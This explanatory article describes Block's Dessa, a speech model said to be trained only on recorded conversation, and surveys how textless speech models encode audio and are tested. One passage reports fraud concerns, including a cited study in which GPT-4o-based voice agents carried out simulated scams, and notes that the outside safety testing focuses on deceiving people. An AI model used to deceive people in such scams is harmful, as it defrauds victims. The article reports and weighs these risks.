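# How Block's Dessa learned conversation from audio alone, without text or pretrained models

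## What Block announced, and how other voice systems depend on text

Dessa is an artificial-intelligence model that holds spoken conversations. Jack Dorsey, co-founder and chairman of Block, the American payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced it on 23 October 2026. Block says on its web page *Dessa* that it trained the model from scratch on recordings of human conversation, without text or pretrained models (models that have already learned from other data and that developers reuse as a starting point or a component). According to Block, Dessa learned its words, grammar and facts from these recordings. Most other systems that can hold a spoken conversation use text at some stage to learn language.

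Block calls the model a research preview. The public can listen to recordings of people talking with Dessa but cannot talk to it. A small group of AI safety researchers is getting early access. EconoTimes reported in *Block Limits Dessa Early Access to AI Safety Researchers* (2026) that Block had given no date for a wider release.

Ragavan Thurairatnam leads the team's six researchers and three interns, and the group reports directly to Dorsey. It is named after a Toronto startup where several of them used to work. According to BetaKit's *Toronto machine learning startup Dessa acquired by Square*, that company began in 2016 as DeepLearni.ng, built machine-learning applications for large firms such as banks, and had Thurairatnam as a co-founder and head of machine learning. Square (2020), as Block was then called, announced the purchase on 7 February 2020 and praised the startup's work on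 detecting deepfakes, which are fabricated audio and video of real people. The startup had also made a fairly well-known deepfake of the podcaster Joe Rogan. Vice reported on the imitation, which engineers including Hashiam Kadhim and Rayhane Mama, both now on the Dessa team, generated from text inputs. Unlike that software, which voiced words someone had typed, Dessa also has to produce the words.

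A later project by the same people, *NWT* (Mama, Tyndel and colleagues, 2021), is closer to Block's reasoning about text. It generated video of the comedian John Oliver from the sound of speech, after training on 33.4 hours of his television show. Earlier systems had converted sound to video through a hand-designed set of key points on the face, but the team objected that these discard small differences in expression that people care about. They let the software learn its own compressed description of the video instead. Block similarly objects that text, though a convenient intermediate step in voice assistants, discards information that matters. The resemblance shows a long-standing preference in this group, but it is not evidence of how they built Dessa.

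### Language models and the cascade

A language model is a program that predicts how a sequence continues. Its developers take a very large amount of text and cut it into short pieces, each a word or part of a word. At every position the model assigns a probability to each piece that could come next, and training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the piece that really came next gets a higher probability. Training pushes down this quantity:

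L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the piece at position t, T is the number of pieces, and p is the probability the model gave to the correct piece, given the pieces before it. Learning spelling and stock phrases lowers L only to a point. To predict what follows "she left the ice cream in the sun and it", a model needs something that works like knowledge of ice cream. This is how grammar and many facts end up in the weights.

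The same formula works for speech if x_t stands for a short stretch of sound. The result is a speech language model, which learns to predict the next piece of speech from the speech before it. A textless model is a speech model trained on audio alone, with no transcripts or other text. By Block's description, Dessa is a textless model, but Block has not said whether it is also a speech language model as defined here.

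A text model usually gets its voice from a cascade, a chain of three systems. The first transcribes what the person says, the second, a text language model, writes a reply, and the third reads it aloud. The Chinese technology publication 爱范儿 likened the result to reading from a script and judged that the great majority of voice assistants on the market still use a cascade (*推特创始人做了个“不识字”的AI，却很会说话*, 2026).

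The French research laboratory Kyutai (2025) describes a good cascade, its own system Unmute. The transcriber works while the person is still talking and predicts whether a silence means they have finished or only paused mid-sentence. A text model writes the reply, and a speech synthesiser starts speaking it before it is complete, using a voice taken from a ten-second sample. So a cascade need not be slow, and its makers can swap in a better text model and gain all of that model's abilities at once.

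The text model cannot easily detect tone of voice because it receives only a transcript, and "I'm fine" looks the same whether the speaker is cheerful or crying. When the system replies, the synthesiser must infer a tone from the words or follow instructions about it. Another Chinese report, IT之家's *Block推出全双工AI语音模型Dessa* (2026), named ElevenLabs v4 and Fish Audio Drama 3 as voice generators that rely on written tags to control emotion.

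### Where text enters a speech-to-speech model

A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without requiring a transcript in between. Some of these models are also full-duplex, meaning they can listen and speak at the same time. This allows interruptions and backchannels, which are short sounds such as "yeah" that show attention without taking the turn. NVIDIA credits Moshi, a model Kyutai released in 2024, with introducing this capability.

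Block criticizes current voice AI for turning speech into text and losing most of the information. This criticism applies well to the cascade but much less to speech-to-speech models, which receive the sound. IT之家 noted that GPT-Live, which OpenAI released earlier in 2026, also listens while it talks, so full-duplex operation is not new with Dessa. Block can claim that Dessa's training is different, since developers of speech-to-speech models have generally relied on text in several ways during training.

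The most common way voice systems depend on text is probably the warm start, in which speech training begins from the weights of a model already trained on text. SpeechGPT, an early example, started from Meta's text model LLaMA. Moshi also started from a text model, and it predicts the written words of its own speech slightly ahead of the sound to guide the audio it generates. Although Moshi is full-duplex and speech-to-speech, it therefore relies on text both in training and during conversation.

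Voice systems can also depend on text through their training data. NVIDIA's list of training data for its full-duplex model VoiceChat includes several collections of plain text alongside recorded telephone calls and audiobooks. Some of that text comes from the training data for its Nemotron text models. The dependence is less obvious when the training audio is itself made from text. *PersonaPlex* (2026) describes another full-duplex NVIDIA model, whose role users set with a written prompt. Its developers trained it on a large set of dialogues that language models wrote and speech synthesisers read aloud.

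si.inc's *hertz dev* reports an earlier test of whether a conversational speech model needs to start from a text model. The developers trained one version that did and one that didn't, and found that their method learned language effectively either way. This makes Block's claim easier to believe, but it doesn't prove that the two approaches can produce equally capable assistants, because people want more from an assistant than fluent speech.

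Commercial developers have good reason to keep text for knowledge and for getting things done. IT之家 observed that mainstream voice models usually need a large language model for knowledge. 爱范儿 contrasted Dessa with Grok Voice 3.0, which the AI company xAI released at almost the same time and which combines native speech with a text model's reasoning. By xAI's figures, its voice system takes about 20,000 customer-service calls a day for the satellite internet provider Starlink and resolves about 70 per cent of them without a human. That work requires looking things up and operating other software while the customer waits. Block has not shown Dessa doing this kind of work and does not claim to have.

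### Block's factual claims

The announcement has a jokey tone, and much of it concerns how Dessa sounds. The checkable statements are few.

Dessa is a full-duplex model that takes audio as input and produces audio as output. According to Block, the model generates the words, timing and voice in the recordings without human steering, and the subtitles were added afterwards. Block also says that Dessa learned only from human speech and that, as far as the company knows, no earlier model trained only on speech could hold a realistic live conversation.

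Block trained the model on a single NVIDIA GB200 NVL72, a rack about the size of a large wardrobe that links 72 graphics processors so they can work as one machine. The rack is expensive, but it is tiny compared with the data centres where leading companies train text models. Block has not said how long the training took, so the total amount of computation is unknown.

Running the finished model takes far less computing power than training it. Block says that it works locally on a MacBook Pro with Apple's M4 Max chip or better, and that it runs faster than real time, meaning it produces a second of speech in less than a second. The announcement makes these claims in two neighbouring sentences, and press reports have combined them into one claim about speed on a laptop. That reading is reasonable, because a model that fell behind real time on the laptop could not hold a live conversation there,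 but how much faster than real time it runs on the laptop is unknown.

Block also says that Dessa learned from "hundreds of times fewer words" than large language models do, though it concedes that those models also have to learn programming languages. Some reports get this figure wrong, including The News International's *Block's Dessa AI voice model learned to talk without text* (2026), which gives it as thousands of times fewer. The mistake may come from a different comparison a few lines later, where Block says that a spoken word takes up thousands of times more bytes than the same word in text.

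That second figure is easy to check. At 24,000 samples a second and two bytes a sample, a common quality for recorded speech, a word that lasts 0.4 seconds fills 19,200 bytes. A typed word with its space fills about six, so the ratio is 3,200. With 300 times fewer words but 3,200 times more bytes per word, Dessa's recordings would be around ten times larger, as raw data, than the text used to train a large language model. Dessa may have needed few words, but it still had a lot of data to process. Most of those bytes describe voices, rooms and microphones, and the model had to find the language among them without help from spelling.

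The comparison by word count is also loose, because Block does not name the text model it is comparing against, and text models are trained on very different amounts of text.

### How people received it

Reporters agreed that the voices are convincing. Caffier (2026), in *Check Out the Many Uncanny, Human-ish Voices From Block's New AI Model*, thought ChatGPT sounded "downright robotic" next to Dessa. Caffier also noticed that in a guessing game with a Block intern, Dessa named the right object at once but kept guessing after the intern said Dessa had won. This lapse shows that Dessa's delivery can be excellent even when its grasp of where the conversation stands is poor, a distinction listeners tend to miss. The Verge also found some of the chats awkward.

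The sharpest criticism concerned fraud. Croucher (2026), in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, argued that people used to know immediately from an artificial-sounding voice that nobody was there, and that losing this signal helps scammers. EconoTimes cited a 2024 University of Illinois study in which voice agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 36 per cent of simulated scams. The agents also had a web browser. EconoTimes noted that the study did not test whether they could persuade a victim and did not involve Dessa. Croucher's concern is that a voice can win a victim's trust, and Dessa's naturalness is plainly relevant to that. Block has asked its outside safety researchers to look for risks it has not anticipated, and IT之家 describes the deception of people as the focus of that testing.

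All of these judgments rest on the same public evidence, a set of clips that Block chose.

### What Block has not disclosed

Block has published no known technical paper on Dessa, and by early December 2026 no researcher with early access appears to have published a report. EconoTimes listed the model's scale, the volume of its training data and its evaluation results among the missing details, and 爱范儿 concluded that without the training details and the size, outsiders can hardly judge how far the approach could go. The full list is longer:

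- **Size.** Block has not given the number of weights. The laptop requirement sets a rough ceiling.
- **Recordings.** Neither the number of hours nor the source is public, so nobody outside knows whose conversations these were or whether the speakers agreed to this use. The privacy notice beneath the announcement covers visitors to the website only.
- **Languages.** The lines that Block and reporters quote are in English. Block lists the question of how efficiently such models can pick up new languages among those it hopes researchers will study.
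- **Representation of sound.** Dessa might work with a fixed set of symbols for short stretches of sound, or with continuous numbers, and at any of a wide range of time steps per second.
- **Architecture.** Block calls Dessa a deep learning model, which describes nearly all of modern AI.
- **Course of training.** The duration is missing. So is any word on whether a second phase followed the first, as it does with chat assistants, which developers first train to predict text and then train further to behave well. IT之家 also thought it unclear whether labels of some kind still control the emotion in Dessa's voice.
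- **Test scores.** There are none, on any benchmark, public or internal.

The last omission probably matters most, because with scores on standard tests of vocabulary, grammar or factual questions, outsiders could compare Dessa with earlier textless models even without knowing its design.

### What "no text, no pretrained models" rules out

The announcement's scientific interest depends on this phrase. Block has not defined its terms, so this section considers what the phrase excludes if Block means it literally, and what it leaves open.

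Training without pretrained models rules out a warm start, so Dessa's weights must have begun as random numbers, with no language in them. If Dessa names a film in one of the clips, somebody in the recordings must have said the title, whereas a model with a text model inside it may have drawn the title from an encyclopedia article that the text model learned from.

Transcripts are also ruled out as training data, both as input and as a prediction target. Dessa therefore cannot have learned to write out its own words as it speaks, as Moshi does.

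A company could also train a model only on audio of speech synthesisers reading out dialogues written by a text model. It could truthfully say that the new model never saw a written word, but the model would still pick up much of the text model's knowledge and manner. Block says it used "nothing but human conversation", which rules this out if its filters kept machine-made speech out of the collection, a difficult task with recent recordings.

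The phrase leaves open whether Block used text or pretrained models to prepare the recordings or test Dessa. Block could have done both and still have trained Dessa on sound alone. Anyone who gathers thousands of hours of conversation has to discard music, unwanted languages and bad sound, and may have to separate speakers who talk over each other. Developers commonly do this with existing software, some of it pretrained, and an automatic transcript is a convenient way to check what a recording contains. To test whether a speech model's output makes sense, researchers often transcribe it and use a text model to score the transcript.

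Using transcripts this way would matter little to the question of whether a machine can acquire language from audio. The transcripts influence which recordings the model is trained on, or which version of it the team keeps, but they put no written words into its weights. They would matter somewhat more to the comparison with babies, who, as Block points out, learn to talk before they see a written word. No one uses a speech recogniser to sort the conversations a baby hears.

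The most important ambiguity is about the part of the system that turns sound into something a model can predict. Many speech models use a separate encoder for this, which developers train first and then hold fixed while the main model learns. An encoder trained on transcripts would contradict "no text", and one that another laboratory had trained on audio alone would contradict "no pretrained models". If the Dessa team trained its own encoder on its own recordings and then trained the conversational model on top, the encoder would strictly count as a pretrained model, since it had finished learning before the second stage began. Plenty of engineers would still call the whole system trained from scratch.

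The team's earlier work gives a small hint of what its members mean by "pretrained". Mama and colleagues trained their John Oliver system in these two stages. They first trained a compressor for the video and froze its weights, then trained a model to predict the compressor's codes from the audio. In the same paper, they say that their method, unlike a related one, does not need a pretrained VGGNet, an image-recognition network from outside. So in 2021 they used "pretrained" for a network that someone else had supplied, but not for the compressor they had trained themselves. If they still use the word this way, Dessa may well contain an encoder that the team trained on audio beforehand. If Block means it more strictly, a single model had to learn to represent sound and to converse in one process, which would be the more unusual design.

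## Turning recorded speech into units a model can predict

The encoder matters because a language model cannot easily learn from raw audio. A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the air pressure at one instant. At 150 words a minute, a word lasts 0.4 seconds on average, which takes 9,600 numbers at 24,000 samples a second. A text model usually predicts the same word in one or two steps.

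WaveNet, an influential speech generator, predicts sound one sample at a time, but Borsos, Marinier and colleagues (2022) noted in *AudioLM* that it produces something like babbling unless its developers also supply a description of the words. Neighbouring samples are so alike that a model can predict most of them by continuing the curve, and learning grammar improves its predictions very little. Length is also a problem. Five minutes of sound contain 7.2 million samples, and in the transformer, the usual design for language models, the computation needed for standard attention grows with the square of the sequence length.

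A typed word is always the same string of letters, but Block points out that a person who repeats a sentence in exactly the same way still produces different data. A model therefore has to learn that thousands of different stretches of sound are all the word "cream" before it can learn what tends to follow that word.

A recording also doesn't show where one word stops and the next starts, since speakers rarely pause between them. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) explains that an utterance contains many individual sounds, that these vary in length and have no marked boundaries, and that the learner starts without a list of possible sounds.

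Block's figure of thousands of times more bytes per word is correct for raw recordings. A spoken word takes 3,200 times as many bytes as a written one at 24,000 samples a second, and about 2,100 times as many at 16,000, a common rate for speech encoders. But few speech models have to predict all those bytes, because their developers first convert the sound into a more compact form. With the common methods, a spoken word is only about two to fifty times larger than a written one.

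### Units found by clustering

HuBERT is a network that converts each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers, called features. Hsu and colleagues trained it on audiobook recordings without transcripts. This training is self-supervised, meaning the answers the network must predict come from the recordings themselves.

It begins with a crude sorting of sounds. For each short frame of audio, Hsu and colleagues computed 39 numbers that summarise how energy is distributed across frequencies and how that distribution is changing. They then grouped the frames with k-means, a simple clustering method. It places k centres among the data, assigns every frame to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its frames, and repeats until the centres settle. If f_t is the list of numbers for frame t and c_j is centre j, the label of the frame is

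z_t = argmin_j ‖f_t − c_j‖²

or in words, the number of the nearest centre. With 100 clusters the labels are poor, but they correspond loosely to speech sounds.

The next step is masked prediction, in which the network receives the recording with roughly half of it blanked out in 200-millisecond stretches and predicts the cluster labels of the missing frames. Hsu and colleagues scored it on those frames only. A network can do well on visible frames by imitating the clustering, but to fill a gap it needs to learn which sounds tend to occur together, and so something about words. This works even when the labels are inaccurate, as long as the errors are consistent.

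After this first round, the network's features describe speech better than the original 39 numbers. Hsu and colleagues therefore clustered features from one of its middle layers, this time into 500 groups, and trained again on the new labels.

Lakhotia, Kharitonov and colleagues used these features to build a complete textless system in *On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio* (2021). HuBERT produces 50 feature vectors for each second of audio. They sorted the vectors into 50, 100 or 200 clusters and treated each cluster number as a speech unit, a symbol that stands for a short stretch of sound. A recording becomes a string such as 10 11 11 11 21, which they shortened to 10 11 21 because removing immediate repeats improved the results. They then trained a language model on the strings from 6,000 hours of audiobooks, as one would train it on text.

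To turn units back into sound, Lakhotia and colleagues adapted a speech synthesiser to take unit numbers as input instead of letters. It produces a spectrogram, a chart of the energy at each frequency over time, and a second program called a vocoder converts this into a waveform. When they encoded real speech using a set of 200 units and rebuilt it, human transcribers got 11 to 12 per cent of the characters wrong, about as many as for speech synthesised from the original text.

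The synthesiser had learned from one person's recordings, so every speaker came out sounding like that person. Removing repeated units also deletes information about how long each sound lasted, so the synthesiser has to make up a rhythm. That may be acceptable for an audiobook, but in conversation a drawn-out "well" can mean the speaker disagrees.

### Codes from a codec

A codec is a learned compressor that turns audio into codes and back. Its encoder reduces each frame of sound to a vector, a quantizer replaces the vector with the closest entry in a stored list called a codebook, and a decoder turns the chosen entries into sound. Developers train all three parts together to make the rebuilt sound resemble the original, so the codes have to preserve the voice, the room's acoustics and the background noise as well as the words.

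With a single codebook this quickly becomes impossible. The designers of *SoundStream* (2021), one of the first codecs of this type, worked out that at 6,000 bits a second they would need a codebook with 2^80 entries. Their solution was residual vector quantization, which rounds the vector in several stages. The first codebook gives a rough approximation, the second approximates the error that remains, and so on. For an encoder vector z and Q codebooks, the procedure starts with r_0 = z and repeats two steps for i = 1, …, Q:

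k_i = argmin_k ‖r_{i−1} − c_{i,k}‖

r_i = r_{i−1} − c_{i,k_i}

Here c_{i,k} is entry k of codebook i, and r_i is the error left after stage i. The codec stores only the numbers k_1, …, k_Q, and the decoder adds up the corresponding entries.

Suppose z = (3.2, 1.1) and the first codebook contains (4, 0), (0, 4), (−4, 0) and (0, −4). The nearest entry is (4, 0), which leaves an error of (−0.8, 1.1). If the second codebook contains (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the nearest entry to that error is (−1, 1). The decoder adds (4, 0) and (−1, 1) to get (3, 1). The second stage reduces the distance from the true vector from 1.36 to 0.22. Together, the two codebooks hold eight entries but can express sixteen sums. At a realistic size, eight codebooks of 1,024 entries offer 2^80 combinations while storing only 8,192 vectors.

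Mimi, the codec inside Kyutai's full-duplex model Moshi, has eight codebooks of 2,048 entries, so each code takes 11 bits. *Moshi* (2024), the paper on that model, gives Mimi's frame rate as only 12.5 time steps a second, which makes 12.5 × 8 × 11 = 1,100 bits a second. Mimi's encoder uses only sound that has already arrived, so it can run during a live conversation. Predicting its 100 codes a second one at a time would be too slow for a large model, so Kyutai runs the large model once per frame and has a smaller network fill in the eight codes.

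Codec designers still build on this scheme. *WaveRVQ* (2026) applies it to the waveform instead of the encoder's vectors, so each stage encodes the part of the sound that earlier stages did not reconstruct.

### Continuous vectors

Rounding always loses some detail, and a model can avoid this loss by predicting the vectors themselves. But a language model normally ends with a softmax, which gives every item on a fixed list a probability. *Efficient Speech Language Modeling via Energy Distance in Continuous Latent Space* (2025) notes that predicting continuous vectors is more complex, because there is no such list. Training the model to output one best guess doesn't work well either, because the guess tends towards an average of everything that could come next, such as a flat pitch when the speaker's pitch might rise or fall.

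Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2025), in *Flow-SLM*, dealt with this by flow matching, a method that gradually turns random noise into a plausible vector. During training they mix the true next vector x₁ with a noise vector x₀ in a random proportion s between 0 and 1:

x_s = s·x₁ + (1 − s)·x₀

(This leaves out a tiny constant.) A network v receives the mixture and the preceding speech, and learns the direction from the noise to the true vector by reducing

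‖v(x_s, s, context) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

To generate speech, the system starts from fresh noise and takes 32 small steps in the directions the network predicts. Different noise leads to a different but plausible sound, so the system doesn't have to average the possible sounds.

When Chou and colleagues replaced discrete codes with continuous vectors, the speech lost much of its meaning. They concluded that the model was learning to make each frame follow smoothly from the last at the expense of what was being said. They therefore had it predict four upcoming speech units before predicting the vector. To check the content, they transcribed the generated speech and measured how hard the transcripts were for a text model to predict. The score was 179 with the units and 407 without them, where lower is better. Similarity to the original speaker was slightly higher without the units, at 0.42 compared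 with 0.37. *Are discrete units necessary for Spoken Language Modeling?* (2022) cites an older comparison in which discrete units also outperformed continuous features, in that case for speech recognition.

Chou and colleagues started their system, which they call textless, from the weights of a text model and used Mimi as the encoder. It had a warm start under the definitions used here, and it would not fit Block's description of Dessa. The prediction method does not require text, however. *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026) uses the same combination of units and vectors in two models, one that predicts from past speech alone and one that also uses text.

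A continuous representation does not need a learned encoder. At Apple, Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models*, used plain spectrograms, which an ordinary formula computes from the recording, with 80 numbers per frame and 80 frames a second. Their model generated 30 seconds at a time by diffusion, a relative of flow matching that also starts from noise. The drawback is that spectrograms make long sequences. They estimated that one second of speech takes 80 frames but only four text tokens (the words and word pieces a text model predicts). When they merged neighbouring frames to shorten the sequence, every measure of quality got worse.

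*A Unifying Perspective on Audio Generative Modeling* (2026) describes this choice as a trade-off between the frame rate and the size of each vector. Apple's spectrograms have 80 frames a second with 80 numbers in each, while Mimi's internal vectors, before rounding, have 12.5 frames a second with 512 numbers in each. Both come to 6,400 numbers a second. With Mimi, the model has far fewer steps to predict, but each step is much harder.

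### What each representation keeps

AudioLM, a speech generator from Google, uses both clustered units and codec codes, and Borsos and colleagues measured what each preserves. The units come from w2v-BERT, a self-supervised encoder comparable to HuBERT, and the codes come from SoundStream. The table compares these with the other discrete representations, assuming 0.4 seconds per word.

| Representation | Frames or samples per second | Bits per second | Bytes per word |
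|---|---|---|---|
| Recording, 16 bits a sample | 24,000 | 384,000 | 19,200 |
| SoundStream in AudioLM, 12 codes of 10 bits | 50 | 6,000 | 300 |
| Mimi, 8 codes of 11 bits | 12.5 | 1,100 | 55 |
| HuBERT, one of 100 units | 50 | 332 | 17 |
| w2v-BERT in AudioLM, one of 1,024 units | 25 | 250 | 12.5 |
| Written word with its space | – | – | 6 |

The HuBERT figure is an upper limit because it assumes that all 100 units are equally common and counts repeated units. Lakhotia and colleagues measured 168 bits a second, or about eight bytes a word, which is close to the size of a written word. Text models still use less data per word, though. Moshi's text component has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token takes about 15 bits. At Apple's estimate of four tokens for every three words, that is 2.5 bytes a word.

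Dessa's training recordings contained 300 times fewer words than a text model's training set but still took up about ten times more data. If Dessa predicts codes as compact as Mimi's, the same speech would be about a thirtieth the size of the text.

As well as being compact, a representation should separate similar sounds. Borsos and colleagues tested this with two recordings of one short sound sequence, such as "bit", and one of another, such as "bet". They counted how often a "bit" was closer to the "bet" than to the other "bit", an error that guessing would produce 50 per cent of the time. With different speakers, the error rate was 7.6 per cent for the w2v-BERT units and 28.7 per cent for SoundStream codes at 2,000 bits a second. The SoundStream codes did better on an automatic score for how closely rebuilt audio resembles the original, with 3.3 against 1.1 for the w2v-BERT units.

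The w2v-BERT units did well on words mostly because of what the encoder learned to do, not just because they are coarse. When Borsos and colleagues compared w2v-BERT with SoundStream at the same 6,000 bits a second, the errors were 6.2 and 26.6 per cent respectively, and the audio scores were 1.4 and 3.9. An encoder trained to fill gaps in speech learns features that help predict words, while one trained to rebuild the waveform has to capture echoes as well as words.

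Extra detail in the units can still make a language model worse at learning words. With HuBERT features, Lakhotia and colleagues rebuilt speech most clearly using a set of 200 units, but their language model was better at telling real words from invented ones with 100. Borsos and colleagues trained a language model on SoundStream codes alone and had it continue a four-second recording. The continuation kept the speaker's voice and the sound of the room, but the words were inconsistent and often close to babble.

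AudioLM avoids this by predicting the two levels in order. One transformer generates the w2v-BERT units for the whole passage. A second uses them to predict the first four SoundStream codes in each frame, which carry the speaker's identity and the recording conditions. A third adds the remaining eight codes for fine detail. In a listening test with ten-second clips, people correctly distinguished AudioLM's continuations from real recordings 51.2 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing.

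Borsos and colleagues also tested which level encodes the speaker's voice. When they generated new codes from the units of a real recording, a classifier identified the original speaker among 291 only 3.2 per cent of the time. When AudioLM also had three seconds of the speaker's codes to continue from, the classifier was right 92.6 per cent of the time. Rhythm and intonation barely changed between versions generated from the same units, so these units seem to keep much of the prosody (the pitch, loudness, rhythm and stress of speech) even though they lose the speaker's voice.

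This matters for conversation because AudioLM predicts its units without using the codes. Borsos and colleagues assume that upcoming content depends on earlier content and not on acoustic detail. That is reasonable for continuing an audiobook, but in a conversation a shaky voice should change the reply, and in AudioLM it can do so only if the units happen to record the shakiness.

AudioLM also can't hold a live conversation, because it generates all the units for a passage before it starts on the sound. Self-supervised encoders are another obstacle because they normally use later sound to interpret earlier sound. Kyutai addressed both problems by building the two levels into Mimi. It trained the first of Mimi's eight codes to match features from WavLM, a self-supervised encoder from Microsoft. WavLM could use later sound during that training, but Mimi doesn't need WavLM afterwards.

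Initially, this made the first code much better at separating speech sounds but made the audio worse, because the other seven codes had to correct whatever the first one left out. Kyutai then took the first code out of the chain and ran it alongside the other seven, which reduced the trade-off but didn't eliminate it.

### Better units from audio alone

HuBERT's units vary with background noise and neighbouring sounds, so one consonant can receive several numbers. In *SpidR*, Poli, Luthra and colleagues (2025) tried to learn cleaner units, again without text, and to avoid HuBERT's alternation between clustering and training.

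SpidR trains two copies of one network, a "student" that receives audio with gaps and a "teacher" that receives the complete audio. At each of the top eight layers, SpidR assigns the teacher's features to the nearest of 256 codebook entries, and the same layer of the student predicts that entry for the missing frames. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's, and the codebooks follow the teacher's features, so the clusters form while the network learns. An earlier system, DinoSR, made all of these predictions from the student's last layer, and its codebooks tended to collapse to a few used entries, which SpidR's layer-by-layer prediction largely prevents.

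On difficult recordings with different speakers, SpidR's features confused similar sounds 4.95 per cent of the time, compared with 6.49 per cent for HuBERT's. Language models using 50 SpidR units also recognised real words better than those using 500 HuBERT units. Training SpidR took 369 processor-hours, compared with 1,984 for HuBERT.

SpidR does not solve the other half of the problem, preserving the speaker and the acoustic detail, which Poli and colleagues say is beyond their method. They also trained it only on English audiobooks, which are much tidier than conversation.

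Developers who use text can get compact units more easily. *TASTE2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attaches one continuous vector of vocal detail to each text token, so speech takes no more steps than writing. The system kept 98.2 per cent of its underlying text model's accuracy on a question-answering test, compared with 83.1 per cent for Moshi. A textless model can't use this method because it has no text tokens.

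### Which representations would fit Dessa

Block has not named the representation that Dessa uses, but its other statements narrow the possibilities. Dessa is full-duplex, so it has to encode speech as it arrives. It also laughs, gasps and gets louder on request, so its output must encode much more than words. HuBERT-style units with a single-voice synthesiser would not be enough, although the units could form one level of the system.

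If Block means "no pretrained models" literally, the team could not have used HuBERT, SpidR or Mimi themselves. It could still have used their methods to train its own encoder, and a lack of computing power would hardly have stopped it. SpidR's training would take about five hours if split evenly across 72 of the older processors that Poli and colleagues used, and Block had 72 newer ones.

Spectrograms fit the strictest reading of Block's phrase because they need no trained encoder, though the team would still need its own vocoder. Apple's results with spectrograms are not very encouraging. Its largest model, with 16 billion weights, produced expressive speech in several voices but had trouble staying coherent over long stretches, even though Ramapuram and colleagues had added features from Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on transcripts.

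The published experiments probably best support a codec trained on Block's own recordings, with a level that encodes words more than acoustic detail. This would also suit the team's experience, since Mama and colleagues invented a type of discrete code, called Memcodes, for the John Oliver system. But that is weak evidence, because they did it five years earlier and for pictures. Most of the experiments also used much smaller models and audiobooks instead of conversation. A large enough model might learn language from the fine acoustic codes that produced only babble in AudioLM.

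## Learning words, grammar and meaning by predicting the next sound

Once a recording has been converted into a string of units, a speech language model can learn from it by predicting the next unit, much as a text model learns from writing. Block has not said whether Dessa learns this way, but the best-documented textless models do. Since 2020, researchers have measured how much language such models learn. Early results were modest, but they improved sharply in 2026.

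### What the training objective rewards

The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its units, each given the units before it:

p(u_1, …, u_n) = p(u_1) · p(u_2 | u_1) · … · p(u_n | u_1, …, u_{n−1})

*Textually Pretrained Speech Language Models* (Hassid, Remez and colleagues, 2023) defines the training loss as the negative logarithm of this product. Dividing it by n gives the average loss L, calculated as for a text model but with units of sound in place of pieces of text. Suppose a string has four units and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5. The product is 0.02 and the average loss is 0.98. Researchers often report e^L, called perplexity. Here it is 2.7, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely units.

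The sentence "The dogs next door bark at the postman" lasts 3.2 seconds at 0.4 seconds a word, or 80 units at 25 units a second. An untrained model with 500 units to choose from starts with a perplexity of about 500. It improves fastest by learning patterns in sounds. A vowel that has just begun will probably continue into the next unit, and no English word starts with "b" followed by "g". Patterns like these help at nearly all 80 positions.

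Knowing words helps less often. After "postm", the rest of the word is almost certain, but its beginning is still hard to predict. Grammar helps at even fewer positions. A model that has learned agreement can predict "bark" rather than "barks" after a plural subject, even though the nearest noun, "door", is singular, but this improves the prediction only where the "s" would come. Knowing the topic makes "postman" more likely than "surgeon", which helps with the first few units of one word.

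By a rough calculation, the later rewards are small. One of the models that Hassid and colleagues trained on 500 units reached a perplexity of 6.65. Over 80 units, lowering the perplexity from 500 to 6.65 reduces the total loss by about 346. If learning agreement raises the probability of the right sound after "bark" from 0.5 to 0.95, it reduces the loss by 0.64, or about a fifth of one per cent as much. Once a model has learned the easy patterns, it can remove that last bit of loss only by learning grammar, but it needs a great many sentences to do so. In text, the same reduction is a much larger share of the total, because the whole sentence is only about eleven tokens long.

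### Three tests of what a model has learned

Perplexity depends on how many different units there are and how long each one lasts, so it can't rank models that use different units. *The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021* (Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2020) introduced tests that avoid this problem. Researchers give a model two recordings that differ in one respect and check which one it rates as more probable. Guessing would score 50 per cent on each of the tests below.

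**sWUGGY** pairs a real word with an invented one, such as "brick" with "blick" or "squalled" with "squilled". Software generated invented words with similar syllables and plausible sound sequences. Nguyen and colleagues then chose the pairs so that counting common sounds, or common pairs of neighbouring sounds, would pick out the real word only about half the time, which means a model must have learned the word itself to do well. Some researchers report scores only for words that occur in LibriSpeech, a standard collection of English audiobook recordings. Scores that include other words are lower, sometimes by more than ten points.

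**sBLIMP** pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, such as "dogs eat meat" and "dogs eats meat". The test has 63,000 pairs of 63 kinds. Some can't be solved by looking only at neighbouring words, such as "the boy can't help himself" and "the boy can't help herself".

Hassid and colleagues adapted **Spoken StoryCloze** from a written test. Each item is a four-sentence story with two possible endings, one right and one wrong. In an invented example, Maria plants tomatoes, waters them, fences out the rabbits and waits for August. In the right ending, she picks a basketful. In the easier version, Topic StoryCloze, the wrong ending comes from an unrelated story, perhaps one about a late bus. In the harder version, the wrong ending is also about Maria but doesn't follow from the story, such as one where she regrets never planting anything. People scored 90.2 per cent on the easier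 version and 79.9 per cent on the harder one.

The two recordings in a pair can differ in length, and a product of many probabilities shrinks with every unit. Researchers therefore usually average over the units, so that a recording doesn't score higher just because it's shorter.

These tests don't require a model to speak. A model can rank "dogs eat meat" above "dogs eats meat" and still be unable to produce a sensible sentence, so researchers also have models generate speech and ask people or text models to rate it.

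### The first textless models

The Zero Resource Speech Challenge is a series of competitions in learning language from recordings without transcripts. According to *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2021* (2021), the organisers adopted sWUGGY and sBLIMP for the 2021 edition and encouraged entrants to train on 960 hours of English audiobooks, or 6,000 hours for larger models.

Nguyen and colleagues trained language models on the 960 hours, using 50 clustered units, as baselines for entrants to beat. A small model that predicted the next unit scored 66.2 per cent on sWUGGY and 52.9 per cent on sBLIMP. A larger model that filled in gaps, and so could use the sound on both sides, scored 75.5 and 56.2 per cent. Both models' grammar scores, on sBLIMP, were barely better than guessing.

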